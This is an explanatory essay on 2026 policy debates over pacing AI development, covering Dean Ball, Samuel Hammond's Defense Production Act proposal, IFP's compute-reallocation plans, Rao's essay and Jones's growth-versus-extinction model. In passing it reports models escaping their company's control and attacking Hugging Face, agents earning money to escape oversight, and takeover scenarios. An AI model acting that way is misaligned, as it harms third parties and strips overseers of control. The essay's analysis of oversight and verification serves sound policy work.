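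Ball told Wiblin that he had found the liability clauses premature and disliked using computing power to decide which models the bill covered. In SB 53, Wiener dropped the liability for harm but kept the computing threshold, despite what Ball called "my best efforts" to get rid of it. The proposal changed more than Ball's views did. SB 53 is roughly the bill that a critic like him would have asked for in 2024, so his support for it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. His own account of o1 is better evidence, because he had called the danger hypothetical and came to think that it was close.

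Ball did not regret the veto. He said that no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented, and that the quieter passage of SB 53 had been healthier for public life. A reply to Ball and two other critics in Lawfare had granted that many of their criticisms were right, but argued that bills of this kind were much better than the average AI bill, and that if they failed to pass, the likely result was worse law or none. The failure of SB 1047 led within a year to a law that Ball preferred. Whether that refutes the prediction depends on the value of the clauses that Wiener gave up, since someone who thought the duty of care was the point of the bill would say that California did get a worse law.

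### Why he wants regulation to wait

Ball generally thinks government should not take large steps to regulate AI until the problem has taken shape. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule influences what people build, which makes the rule hard to undo even after everyone can see it was wrong.

Ball's example was open-source AI, which anybody can download and run. A legislature worried about rogue AI might restrict it. But if the real danger turned out to be a handful of companies with enormous power, open models might have been the best protection, and the law would have helped to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Ball argued that nobody knew enough to choose whether to restrict open models. He did not claim to know that companies would gain such power, and he was willing to consider that open source might be "terrible".

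He made the same point about how models learn, arguing that a rule written for one design could be useless for another. Engineers wanted AI that could learn new skills while in use. They might do this by giving a model a much larger working memory, in which case the existing ways of governing models would mostly still work. Or they might build a model that continually rewrote itself, and a test before release would then reveal little about the system people were using a month later.

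The rule has exceptions. Mathematicians know that a large enough quantum computer would break most of today's encryption, and how to build encryption that would survive it, so governments were right to prepare early. Ball thought parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar. In other areas he wanted high confidence before imposing anything on the public. He would bet his own money on a forecast he thought 60 or 70 per cent likely, but he would not base a law on it.

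Wiblin answered that the situation would always change too fast for anyone to see it clearly, and that legislators who waited for the danger to arrive might have no time left to develop a response. He added that they could also learn from an early law, as a software company learns from an early version of a product. Ball replied mainly that people should trust their own foresight less. That is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a decision to wait also relies on a forecast that there will be time to act between the evidence and the harm. Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse, because once companies have built data centres and customers depend on them, a rule that would have been easy to adopt in 2024 has powerful opponents.

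### From audits to pacing

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the hardest case for Ball's rule because the harm might come very soon after the first clear evidence. He discussed it in February 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. New models had once arrived every six to nine months, and reasoning models had cut that to three or four. His cautious forecast was that automated research would bring noticeably better models every month or two. He also took seriously his most dramatic forecast, that superintelligence would arrive between a few months and a couple of years after automated research began in earnest.

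Ball still opposed binding safety standards, because he thought officials would write them badly and probably make companies' practices worse. He wanted a way to check what the companies said. SB 53 requires them to follow their published plans, but nobody is responsible for checking that they do. Ball compared this to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company on social media of breaking the new law, and no trusted body existed to decide whether it had. Ball proposed that private organisations, overseen by the federal government, inspect the companies and publish their findings. He disclosed that he advised two organisations doing this kind of work and owned a small stake in one.

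SB 1047, which Ball fought in 2024, would have required outside audits, and so would early drafts of SB 53. Ball thought Wiener had probably been right to remove the requirement from SB 53, since the drafts did not settle who would do the audits or who would check the auditors. "But a premature idea is not a bad idea", he wrote. He had come to support outside audits, but wanted the details worked out first.

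In June Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to run a team on frontier policy. In the Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he told Nathan Labenz that he was "pretty skeptical" of slowdowns and pauses. He expected recursive self-improvement to be more gradual than many people feared. But he thought even a 10 or 20 per cent chance of a sudden leap justified deciding beforehand what would count as one and how the companies would respond. He also liked the idea of a letter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, promising not to treat narrow cooperation on safety as a cartel.

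That same month, he objected to the government holding back finished models. In a passage Willison quotes, he wrote that companies recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so "every week of delay" damages the business that pays for the next model.

A month later he signed "Pacing the Frontier". In his statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that he did not know "whether or when" anyone would need to slow AI down, but that having no plan for how to do it "would be negligent". He named no event that had persuaded him, and he had asked for much the same planning in June, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have changed his mind. His employer, OpenAI, also endorsed the letter, so signing it did not put him at odds with the company, though he had insisted on the right to publish without its approval.

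Ball's decision to sign is mostly consistent with his rule, because the signatories asked for tools and not yet for restrictions. When a problem might take shape very fast, waiting is safe only if the response is prepared in advance. But such tools are also institutions. An international body that monitors data centres would have a budget, a staff and reasons to continue, and a permitted arrangement among the leading companies might suit them long after the emergency had passed. By Ball's own argument about path dependency, building the tools for a slowdown makes a slowdown more likely, including a mistaken one. He had warned in February that companies might capture their inspectors, or join them in lobbying for rules that kept out newcomers, and he has yet to explain why the tools for pacing would be safer.

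### "Moderate prudence"

In August, Ball wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the post.

Ball was comparing the slowdown with the pace that automated research might otherwise produce. Hypothetically, if automated laboratories could produce a new generation of models every week, and governments and companies agreed to allow only one a month, the rate would fall by about three quarters. It would still be three or four times the rate Ball described in February. An accelerationist who wants AI to keep improving at its recent rate would lose nothing by such an agreement, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that rate was already too fast for safety researchers to keep up with.

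Ball thinks AI will probably go extraordinarily well if people exercise what he calls "moderate prudence". He considers this a substantial effort, because when a whole advanced civilisation takes reasonable care, a vast number of capable people are working on the problem. He contrasted this view with two kinds of fatalism, the belief that care is unnecessary because no great change is coming and the belief that the change will overwhelm humanity whatever it does.

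Ball's confidence comes from his view of the limits of intelligence, which he set out in the spring of 2026 in an essay called *2023*. He expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade, but denies that intelligence alone can do everything. On a dry planet about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, he argues, no mind could work out exactly where the rivers would run in fifty years, because no calculation would be faster than waiting for the water to flow. Cells and economies are similarly unpredictable, so controlling them requires time-consuming experiments. Much useful knowledge is also unwritten and held within organisations such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Ball concluded that even an AI that wanted to take over the world would fail, and that pauses and bans were unjustified. He wrote that he would support a ban if he believed an AI could invent working nanotechnology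 overnight.

A reader replied that Ball had set the wrong standard. To take control, machines would need to do the jobs that people do now, including the hardest ones, such as building the machines that make chips. People do those jobs without godlike foresight, so machines would not need to predict rivers. This is a good objection. Ball's argument gives a reason to expect that a takeover would be slow, which would leave time to notice and respond. It does not show that people would win a long contest against machines that were better than them at running an economy. Ball came close to admitting this when he imagined a future in which the country could hardly function without Claude, and said that nobody knew how much harder it would then be to give the next Claude good values.

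In September he wrote about AI agents that might escape human control altogether. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that these "self-sovereign" agents could earn money and buy their own computing power. A year earlier he had told Wiblin that the odds of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity were "quite low". But he had also said that an AI seeking power would do better to start a business than a war, because companies have been the most successful conquerors of modern times. An agent that earns its own money fits that description, so the two statements conflict less than they appear to. He does seem to take the possibility more seriously now.

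### Hammond's argument from liberty

Samuel Hammond reached a similar policy by a different route, and he started much earlier. His essay *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) noted that forecasters expected a first form of general AI in 2026, and that superintelligence would be the next milestone once AI could automate AI research. A week before, Politico had published his *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), about two months after the letter calling for a six-month pause. "AI presents an enormous threat," he wrote there. "It deserves an enormous response." Yet even in May 2023, when both essays appeared, he disagreed with doomers on some points, and he wanted people to use existing AI freely while being careful about the next model. The programme for a conversation that month in the NonZero Newsletter lists a segment on what he thought doomers got wrong, and another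 on his advice to let a thousand plug-ins bloom for GPT-4 "but not GPT-5".

So it would be wrong to call him a convert. His think tank's attack on SB 1047 is no evidence of an earlier indifference to catastrophe, since one can fear superintelligence and still think that a particular bill is badly drafted. What he added in 2026 was a detailed case for coordination, addressed to people who thought that pacing would threaten a free society. Mowshowitz reprints it in full. It runs as follows:

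1. Several American companies are about to automate the whole process of AI research, from generating training data to designing and testing new models. AI already does part of this work.
2. Until now, human slowness has left a gap between one model and the next. Researchers have used the gap to study the new model, and everybody else has used it to repair their defences.
3. The gaps are already too short. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete by itself, could not measure reliably beyond 13 hours. Cybersecurity teams had little time to prepare before hackers could download a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.
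4. Full automation would all but remove the gaps. Hammond expects, at a minimum, an advance as large as that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 every 24 hours, where such an advance used to take three to six months.
5. The companies say that they are not ready for this, but none will stop alone, because its rivals would carry on. No law specifically forbids a company to let the process run indefinitely.
6. The likely results include extreme concentrations of power, weapons of mass destruction in many hands and AI that nobody can control. Any of these could destroy a liberal society.
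7. People therefore need a common authority that can put the gaps back.

Hammond takes the last step of his argument from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a government live in fear of one another and gain by submitting to a power that keeps the peace. Hammond thinks liberalism began with this bargain. He believes that libertarians who oppose every common authority over AI are defending a freedom that will not survive the race.

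The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also the least secure. Hammond observed that a straight line through the dates of recent releases pointed to a new leading model roughly every day by January 2027. But any straight line through shrinking gaps eventually reaches one day, and soon afterwards falls to zero and below. Release dates also depend on marketing. Hammond doubted that daily releases made sense and suspected that companies would keep most new models private. Ball cautiously forecast a better model every month or two, which is about thirty to sixty times slower. The rest of Hammond's argument can still hold at a much slower pace, because if a gap of three to six months is already too short, as his third step says, a gap of one month is worse.

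### An agreement under the Defense Production Act

Hammond's remedy uses section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies when the national defence requires them. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce or when to sell it, but a company that acts within a section 708 agreement has a legal defence if anyone sues it on those grounds. The government used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

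Under Hammond's version, the AI companies would share their knowledge of safety and security and fund an independent non-profit organisation. The non-profit would test models, collect incident reports, set standards and monitor how companies used new models internally before releasing them. The agreement would also include a procedure for the companies to delay or slow development together. Hammond would address China only after the American companies had solved the problem among themselves. He is open to other legal forms for the agreement.

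Section 708 would go further than the Trade Commission letter that Ball favours, since one agency's promise does not stop a private company or another agency from suing. But it would not compel companies to take part, as a Hobbesian sovereign could, because the agreements are voluntary. It would remove a legal obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, but it would not stop a company that prefers to race, and xAI's absence from the July letter suggests there may be at least one. To restrain a company like that, Hammond would need a law or a penalty for staying out, such as the loss of government contracts.

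### Too far, or not far enough

According to Mowshowitz, some opponents of the July letter denounced any groundwork for cooperation as "international tyranny", and others attributed it to the companies' desire for profit. Ball has made more careful versions of both complaints. He argued in *2023* that the government must not take control of AI development or decide what values a model should have, because people will come to depend on AI even to express themselves. He told Labenz that a government monopoly on the most advanced AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. He also warned that companies could use safety as an excuse to collude, for example by agreeing to make their models worse at certain tasks.

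Together, these points make a serious case against Hammond's plan. The leading companies would get permission to coordinate and a say in what counts as safe, and they would have a strong incentive to set standards that a newcomer could not afford to meet. The government, as sponsor, would gain power over all of them at once. Hammond can answer that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than any consortium would, which is true if his forecast is right. But if RSI turns out to be gradual, as Ball expects, America would have accepted a cartel to prevent something that was not going to happen. A time limit and a narrow list of permitted subjects would reduce the danger, and both men want the exemption from competition law to be narrow.

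Critics on the other side think moderate prudence is far too little. Mowshowitz agrees that it would be much better than what companies and governments are doing now, but he thinks Ball has accepted that AI will match people without accepting what a real superintelligence would be like. He argues that if Ball is wrong about the limits of intelligence, ordinary care will fail and people will have to make sacrifices that Ball's plan avoids. Mowshowitz also thinks that if AI development speeds up as much as Hammond expects, humanity is "probably toast" and the liberal order certainly is.

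Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that stopping alone is against a company's interest. The race is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if all stopped. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that a company that continues is risking its own destruction, and is therefore better off stopping even if others don't. He argues that it should stop at once, and that its example would make it easier for others to follow. He does not think it is rational for anyone at a leading laboratory to work on more capable models.

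Irving and Hammond's disagreement could be entirely about how likely the next few models are to cause a disaster. If the chance is small, Hammond is right that only an agreement will work, because a company that stops alone gives up its position and makes the world hardly any safer. But waiting for an agreement is reckless if the chance is large. In August, Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving, but wrote that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

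## The Institute for Progress and Venkatesh Rao: supporting limits in the name of faster progress

Hammond defends pacing as a way to protect a free society, while the Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to prepare for it to protect progress. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded IFP, a think tank in Washington, to speed up science, technology and industry, and much of its work is on subjects like faster building permits and better research funding. IFP already supported some government work on AI, and had asked Congress to enlarge the federal office that tests AI models. In August 2026 it went further, arguing that the government should be ready to limit one kind of AI research.

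Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) set out the full argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, and Noah Smith's newsletter carried a shorter version in two posts. Smith suggested in November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that the debate about self-improvement might be the wrong one. Fist, Khan and colleagues began with the July letter from AI company employees, which in their view made three claims without defending them: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore build the option to slow it down. They found real evidence for the first claim, and thought the other two rested more on argument than on measurement but were too serious to ignore.

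### How close AI is to doing AI research

AI research takes judgement about what to try as well as programming. Fist and Khan think AI is improving quickly at both, though the evidence is stronger for programming. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the length of task that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, if models can complete a one-day task now, they could complete a task of about three days in a year and nearly eleven days in two years. In METR's simple forecasting model, which extends such trends, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. AI companies hope to get there sooner. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028.

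The evidence about judgement comes mostly from Anthropic. In one project, its models proposed and tested ideas about an unsolved problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Two people are a tiny sample, and because the project gave the models a score to raise, it did not test whether they can tell which problems are worth working on.

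Automating 99 per cent of research tasks also does not mean being 99 per cent of the way to research without people. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that AI will advance in sudden leaps, expects companies to give AI any task they can specify clearly. He expects people to keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies release software only moderately faster and still need programmers.

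Fist and Khan were themselves unsure that progress would speed up. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had started a faster trend, but as of August the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration. They also thought full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because of a shortage of chips or data, or diminishing returns to research. AI might also keep improving at mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without improving as much at messier work.

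Three months later, METR published a study of Anthropic, based on unusual access to the company. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Although the study covers one company and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, it removes much of the doubt about whether automation speeds up AI progress at all, but a doubling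 is still far slower than the new generation every day that Hammond fears.

### What faster research could make worse

According to IFP, automated research could do harm by making dangers arrive sooner or by reducing human oversight of the work. It names three dangers that could follow. AI might help attackers in fields such as virology, where defenders cannot prepare in time. Companies might lose control of their models, as OpenAI briefly did in July. And a company that kept its best models to itself might gain enormous power over others.

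Although the think tank is devoted to economic growth, its authors do not play down the last of these worries. They recall how the Dutch East India Company gained a world monopoly on nutmeg in the seventeenth century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. They call the worry speculative in the case of AI, and the example shows only that companies can abuse great power, not that AI will give it to them. But the worry helps to explain why the authors want the benefits of AI to spread. If an AI company uses its strongest models mainly to build stronger ones, the rest of the economy gets little from them, however fast the technology advances.

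### Moving the computing power

IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government and the companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what point. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to two other kinds of work. One is diffusion, the spread of existing AI into ordinary firms, science and public services. The other is research that makes further automation safer, including better control of models and defences against their misuse.

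*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows how large such a shift could be. Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group much more frightened of AI than IFP is. In their example, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its computing power on research to make its models more capable, 19 per cent on serving customers, 4 per cent on safety research and 4 per cent on filters that block misuse. Most of the remainder is idle.

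Suppose the company has a million chips. After the shift, its capability researchers have 190,000 instead of 640,000. Customers have 510,000 instead of 190,000, about 2.7 times as many. Safety research and the misuse filters have 110,000 each instead of 40,000. This trade is attractive to a growth advocate because the chips stay in use and far more of them serve the public.

The trade does not stop AI from improving. If the company kept buying chips until it had about 3.4 million, 19 per cent of them would again come to 640,000, as many as its capability researchers had at the start. A limit on the share of computing power therefore only delays progress, and the faster the total grows, the shorter the delay. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably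 too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

IFP is more relaxed. It expects that even paced research might improve AI much faster than today, and it has not proposed a specific threshold. It mentions some possibilities, such as an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption, or models escaping control and causing more than a set amount of harm. A threshold of this kind could let people with opposite forecasts accept the same rule, since anyone who thinks dangerous acceleration is impossible should expect the limit never to apply. But some of these examples would trigger the limit only after the harm had happened or the weapon existed. If AI were improving every week by then, a government that waited for such a signal would have very little time to use its plan.

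### The seven goals and 23 proposals

The proposals are meant to make a targeted slowdown possible later, and to be worth having even if one is never needed. None of them would slow American AI research now.

| Goal | Proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Make automated AI research more transparent | 2 | Incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Improve the government's ability to understand and respond | 3 | More expert staff, better intelligence on foreign AI |
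| Develop a strategy for managing the risks | 1 | Guidelines for a sudden acceleration |
| Develop technology to verify agreements | 6 | Prizes, test hardware, a pilot data centre |
| Make society more resilient | 2 | Repairs to widely used software, early warning of new pathogens |
| Extend the American lead over China | 7 | Tighter export controls, more electricity |
| Prepare for international cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

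The transparency proposals would fill a gap in the state laws. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face. IFP supports parts of several bills in Congress, including a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, even when they involve models that only the company's own staff use. But it would only ask companies, not require them, to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their unreleased models are improving. That is odd, because a government would need those figures to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's redactions show that even a fairly open company will withhold some of them.

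The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would use this information. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official, and to let it place staff inside the AI companies. CAISI would also write the guidelines for a sudden acceleration, covering thresholds, human oversight, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies.

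The claim that pacing need not mean a pause depends most on verification. If rivals cannot check what a data centre is doing, the only limits they can trust are crude ones, such as shutting it down. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". One method would meter a data centre's electricity, because training a model tends to use more power than answering customers' questions, and to draw it in large coordinated surges. A company might disguise this pattern, at some cost. Another method would rerun a small random sample of the work, much like a tax audit. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. IFP proposes that government, industry and charities form a consortium to develop them, with a contest in which teams would win prizes for breaking mock agreements without getting caught.

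Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the proposals in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), as more of the "pedals and sensing systems" that the AI industry would need in a crisis. His approval is useful because nothing like this will work without the AI companies, but it is also a reason for caution. IFP says it doesn't want an apparatus that would concentrate power in a few companies, yet those same companies would help run the consortium and advise CAISI on where to set the thresholds.

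### Why growth advocates might want limits

Fist and Khan expect that if automated research began to cause serious trouble, the public would demand action and politicians without a plan would choose something crude. They compare pacing with that outcome, rather than with a future in which governments leave AI alone. Their main example is a ban on new data centres, which for a growth advocate would be close to the worst possible law because it would restrict the chips used to design medicines as well as those used to design new AI models.

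Such bans are already a real possibility. IFP's report cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums, New York had paused permits for the largest data centres, and several senators had proposed a national moratorium. Leicht (2026) similarly predicts in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that politicians will eventually try to slow AI. He thinks a pause would be a blunder, but expects politicians to adopt a flawed scheme unless somebody has worked out a better one.

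This evidence helps IFP less than it appears to. People who oppose a nearby data centre may be worried about their electricity bills, which a rule about self-improving AI would not lower. IFP addresses local opposition in a separate proposal, which would let communities volunteer to host data centres in return for money, jobs and protection from higher bills. The polls show that crude laws are popular, but not that preparing for targeted limits would make such laws less likely. Preparing might even make them more likely, because a network of meters and inspectors built for mild limits would also make a full stop easier to enforce.

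IFP responds by favouring measures that would be useful anyway. For example, its proposed early-warning system for new pathogens, which would cost $80 million a year, would help in an ordinary pandemic.

Its other argument for limits is that new technology raises living standards when people use it, and existing AI could do much more than people have yet asked of it. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter made a similar point, but IFP, unlike them, would let stronger models keep arriving, so it has a better answer to anyone who thinks important cures depend on them. Mowshowitz adds that opponents of the July letter say they want AI to go fast, but the future they imagine, though very fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast" compared with what he thinks automated research could bring. A limit, like the temporary slowdown Ball had in mind, might therefore take away little of what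 they want.

### Rao: slow is smooth, and smooth is fast

The essayist Venkatesh Rao states a bolder thesis in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026): "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He published the essay in his newsletter on 13 September, and the technology publisher O'Reilly Media reprinted it nine days later. The subtitle adapts a saying from military training, "slow is smooth, smooth is fast". A soldier who hurries to reload a gun is likely to fumble and lose more time than he saved.

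IFP treats a slowdown as a loss that society should accept only if AI research becomes dangerous enough. Rao's slogan is that going slower is the way to go faster, so an accelerationist should want pacing whether or not research has reached that point. The two positions overlap where IFP suggests that rapid progress may not last unless somebody deals with the risks. But Rao's position needs stronger evidence, because it has to be true in ordinary years as well as in an emergency.

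There is some evidence that pacing can speed up AI. The July attacks led OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend some of their training for a few weeks, a delay that more careful testing might have prevented. But avoiding a few weeks' delay would not justify a large slowdown. If careful work slowed the industry by three months a year, it would have to prevent more than three months of expected delay, for instance by removing a greater than one-in-four chance of a year-long ban. Whether pacing speeds up AI therefore depends on how likely a severe accident or a political backlash is, and nobody can yet measure either probability.

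The saying also comes from a setting in which the person who hurries suffers the consequences of the mistake. An AI company that hurries can keep the extra sales while another company suffers the break-in, as Hugging Face did, or the whole industry faces the new law. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the saying is a better argument for a common rule than for patience at any single company.

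Rao's support for pacing did not bring him closer to the safety movement. Four days later, he published a piece on effective altruism subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." In October he compared the panic about AI to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism. He seems to find many other pacing supporters' view of AI faintly ridiculous.

### Could companies really move their resources?

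Companies could fairly easily move chips from developing models to serving customers, because much of the hardware that trains a model can also run one. Lower prices would help to find buyers for the extra capacity. The companies might welcome the change. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that pacing, however sincerely they propose it, would also benefit them by giving them time to reduce the imbalances that build up when models advance quickly. But AI companies already know what their customers would pay, and IFP says that the leading ones still use more computing power to develop new models than to serve existing ones. They evidently expect the next model to be worth more. Changing that calculation would take a rule, a subsidy or a penalty, and IFP has not said which. It lists as an open question whether the government should try to influence where the resources go.

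Regulators would find it harder to redirect people than chips. A specialist in training algorithms can't readily switch to virology or hospital software design. Some specialists might do useful safety research, while others might leave for a company outside the agreement.

It is also hard to say which work counts as self-improvement. A method that makes a model cheaper to run helps automated researchers as much as it helps customers. Larsen and Dean try to handle one such case by counting some customer use as capability work, because companies train new models on a small part of it. Safety research is harder to separate, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. IFP concedes in a footnote that it "may be impossible to verify in principle" whether a company is using reinforcement learning only to make a model safer. So inspectors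 might be able to confirm that a company had moved chips from training to customers, but could have much more trouble confirming that it had moved them to safety research.

Narayanan has doubts about an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor would be easier to regulate than the size of a model or the harm it might do. He may be right about a complete loop, since an inspector could at least ask whether people still made the important decisions. But companies are now partway to that loop, and it would be much harder to draw a line there.

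### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

IFP wants the United States to extend its AI lead over China and also to be able to slow AI research. One of Smith's readers objected that extending the lead seemed to require the acceleration that the other aim was supposed to prevent.

The objection is partly mistaken, because a country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival. IFP estimates that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and models about eight months ahead. The gap in chip production is much larger, at 50 to 100 times, but China also gets chips through approved sales and smuggling, and rents American ones through cloud services abroad. IFP thinks closing these routes and restricting chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage in computing power to well over 100 times, which would add several months to the lead. Preventing Chinese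 companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add about seven more months. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. America could then give up some of its lead to be more cautious and still be ahead.

Others think America could slow down without first lengthening its lead. Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that slower research would leave this advantage intact. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

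The reader's objection applies more strongly to IFP's plans for more power stations and data centres. In the worked example, capability researchers had as many chips as before once the company had bought enough new ones. If America builds faster, that will happen sooner, so a given limit will delay them for less time. IFP could fix this by making the limit tighten as the total number of chips grows, but it has not proposed this.

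Even a two-year lead may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. IFP also wants to prepare for such an agreement, partly because new techniques may cut the computing power needed to train a given model at least tenfold every year, which would let China train dangerous models whatever America did about chips. IFP hopes a longer lead would give American negotiators more leverage. But Chinese negotiators might see an offer of joint limits as an attempt to make their disadvantage permanent, especially while American intelligence agencies were spying more on Chinese laboratories, as another of the 23 proposals recommends. The United States and the Soviet Union verified arms agreements while spying on each other, but each could already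 destroy the other, and neither was asking its rival to stay behind.

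## What growth economists say about trading faster growth against catastrophe

Limits on AI may greatly reduce growth, although the Institute for Progress and Rao both argue that they need not do so in the end. If each year of caution means a year of lower incomes and later cures, limits are worth having only if they reduce the chance of a catastrophe enough to make up for the loss. Some economists have tried to calculate how large that reduction must be. Their answers depend heavily on how much people who are already rich gain from becoming richer, and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

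Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He wanted to find out which assumptions most affect the answer. He did not try to settle the question for real AI, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

### Jones's gamble

In Jones's simpler model, people choose how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). He treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which consumption stays constant forever if humanity survives.

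Jones argues that people should stop using AI once another year of growth is worth less than the risk it brings. To compare the two, he measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption, and calls it v. A typical American figure for the value of a life is $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of catastrophe, the gain is g and the expected loss is δ × v, so people should continue until v = g/δ.

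Jones sets g at 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He first sets δ at 1 per cent, and admits that his values for it are "completely made up". Then g/δ is 10. Since v is only 6 today, people should use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption c into well-being u:

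u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The number γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The quantity v is u(c) divided by c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit of consumption would add.

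With logarithmic utility, v = ū + log c. Today's consumption is counted as 1, so ū must be 6 to match today's figure. For v to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which makes people about 55 (e⁴) times as rich. At 10 per cent growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. Society should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

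If γ is 2, then v = ūc − 1 and ū must be 7, so v reaches 10 when c is 11/7. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having run a risk of about 2 per cent.

The size of the danger matters just as much. If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below v, and nobody should switch the AI on at all, even with logarithmic utility. The best policy can therefore change from forty years of AI to none. Jones thinks both values of δ are well within the range of uncertainty, and nobody knows how to measure the difference.

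### Why great wealth justifies so little risk

With γ at 2, the formula for well-being becomes 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today and never quite reaches 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth could therefore make a year of life at most a sixth better, while extinction would eliminate all well-being. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so enough doublings can outweigh almost any risk.

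In Jones's fuller model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and face the whole risk of extinction at that moment. If they decline, their consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. If they adopt AI and survive, it grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

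| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

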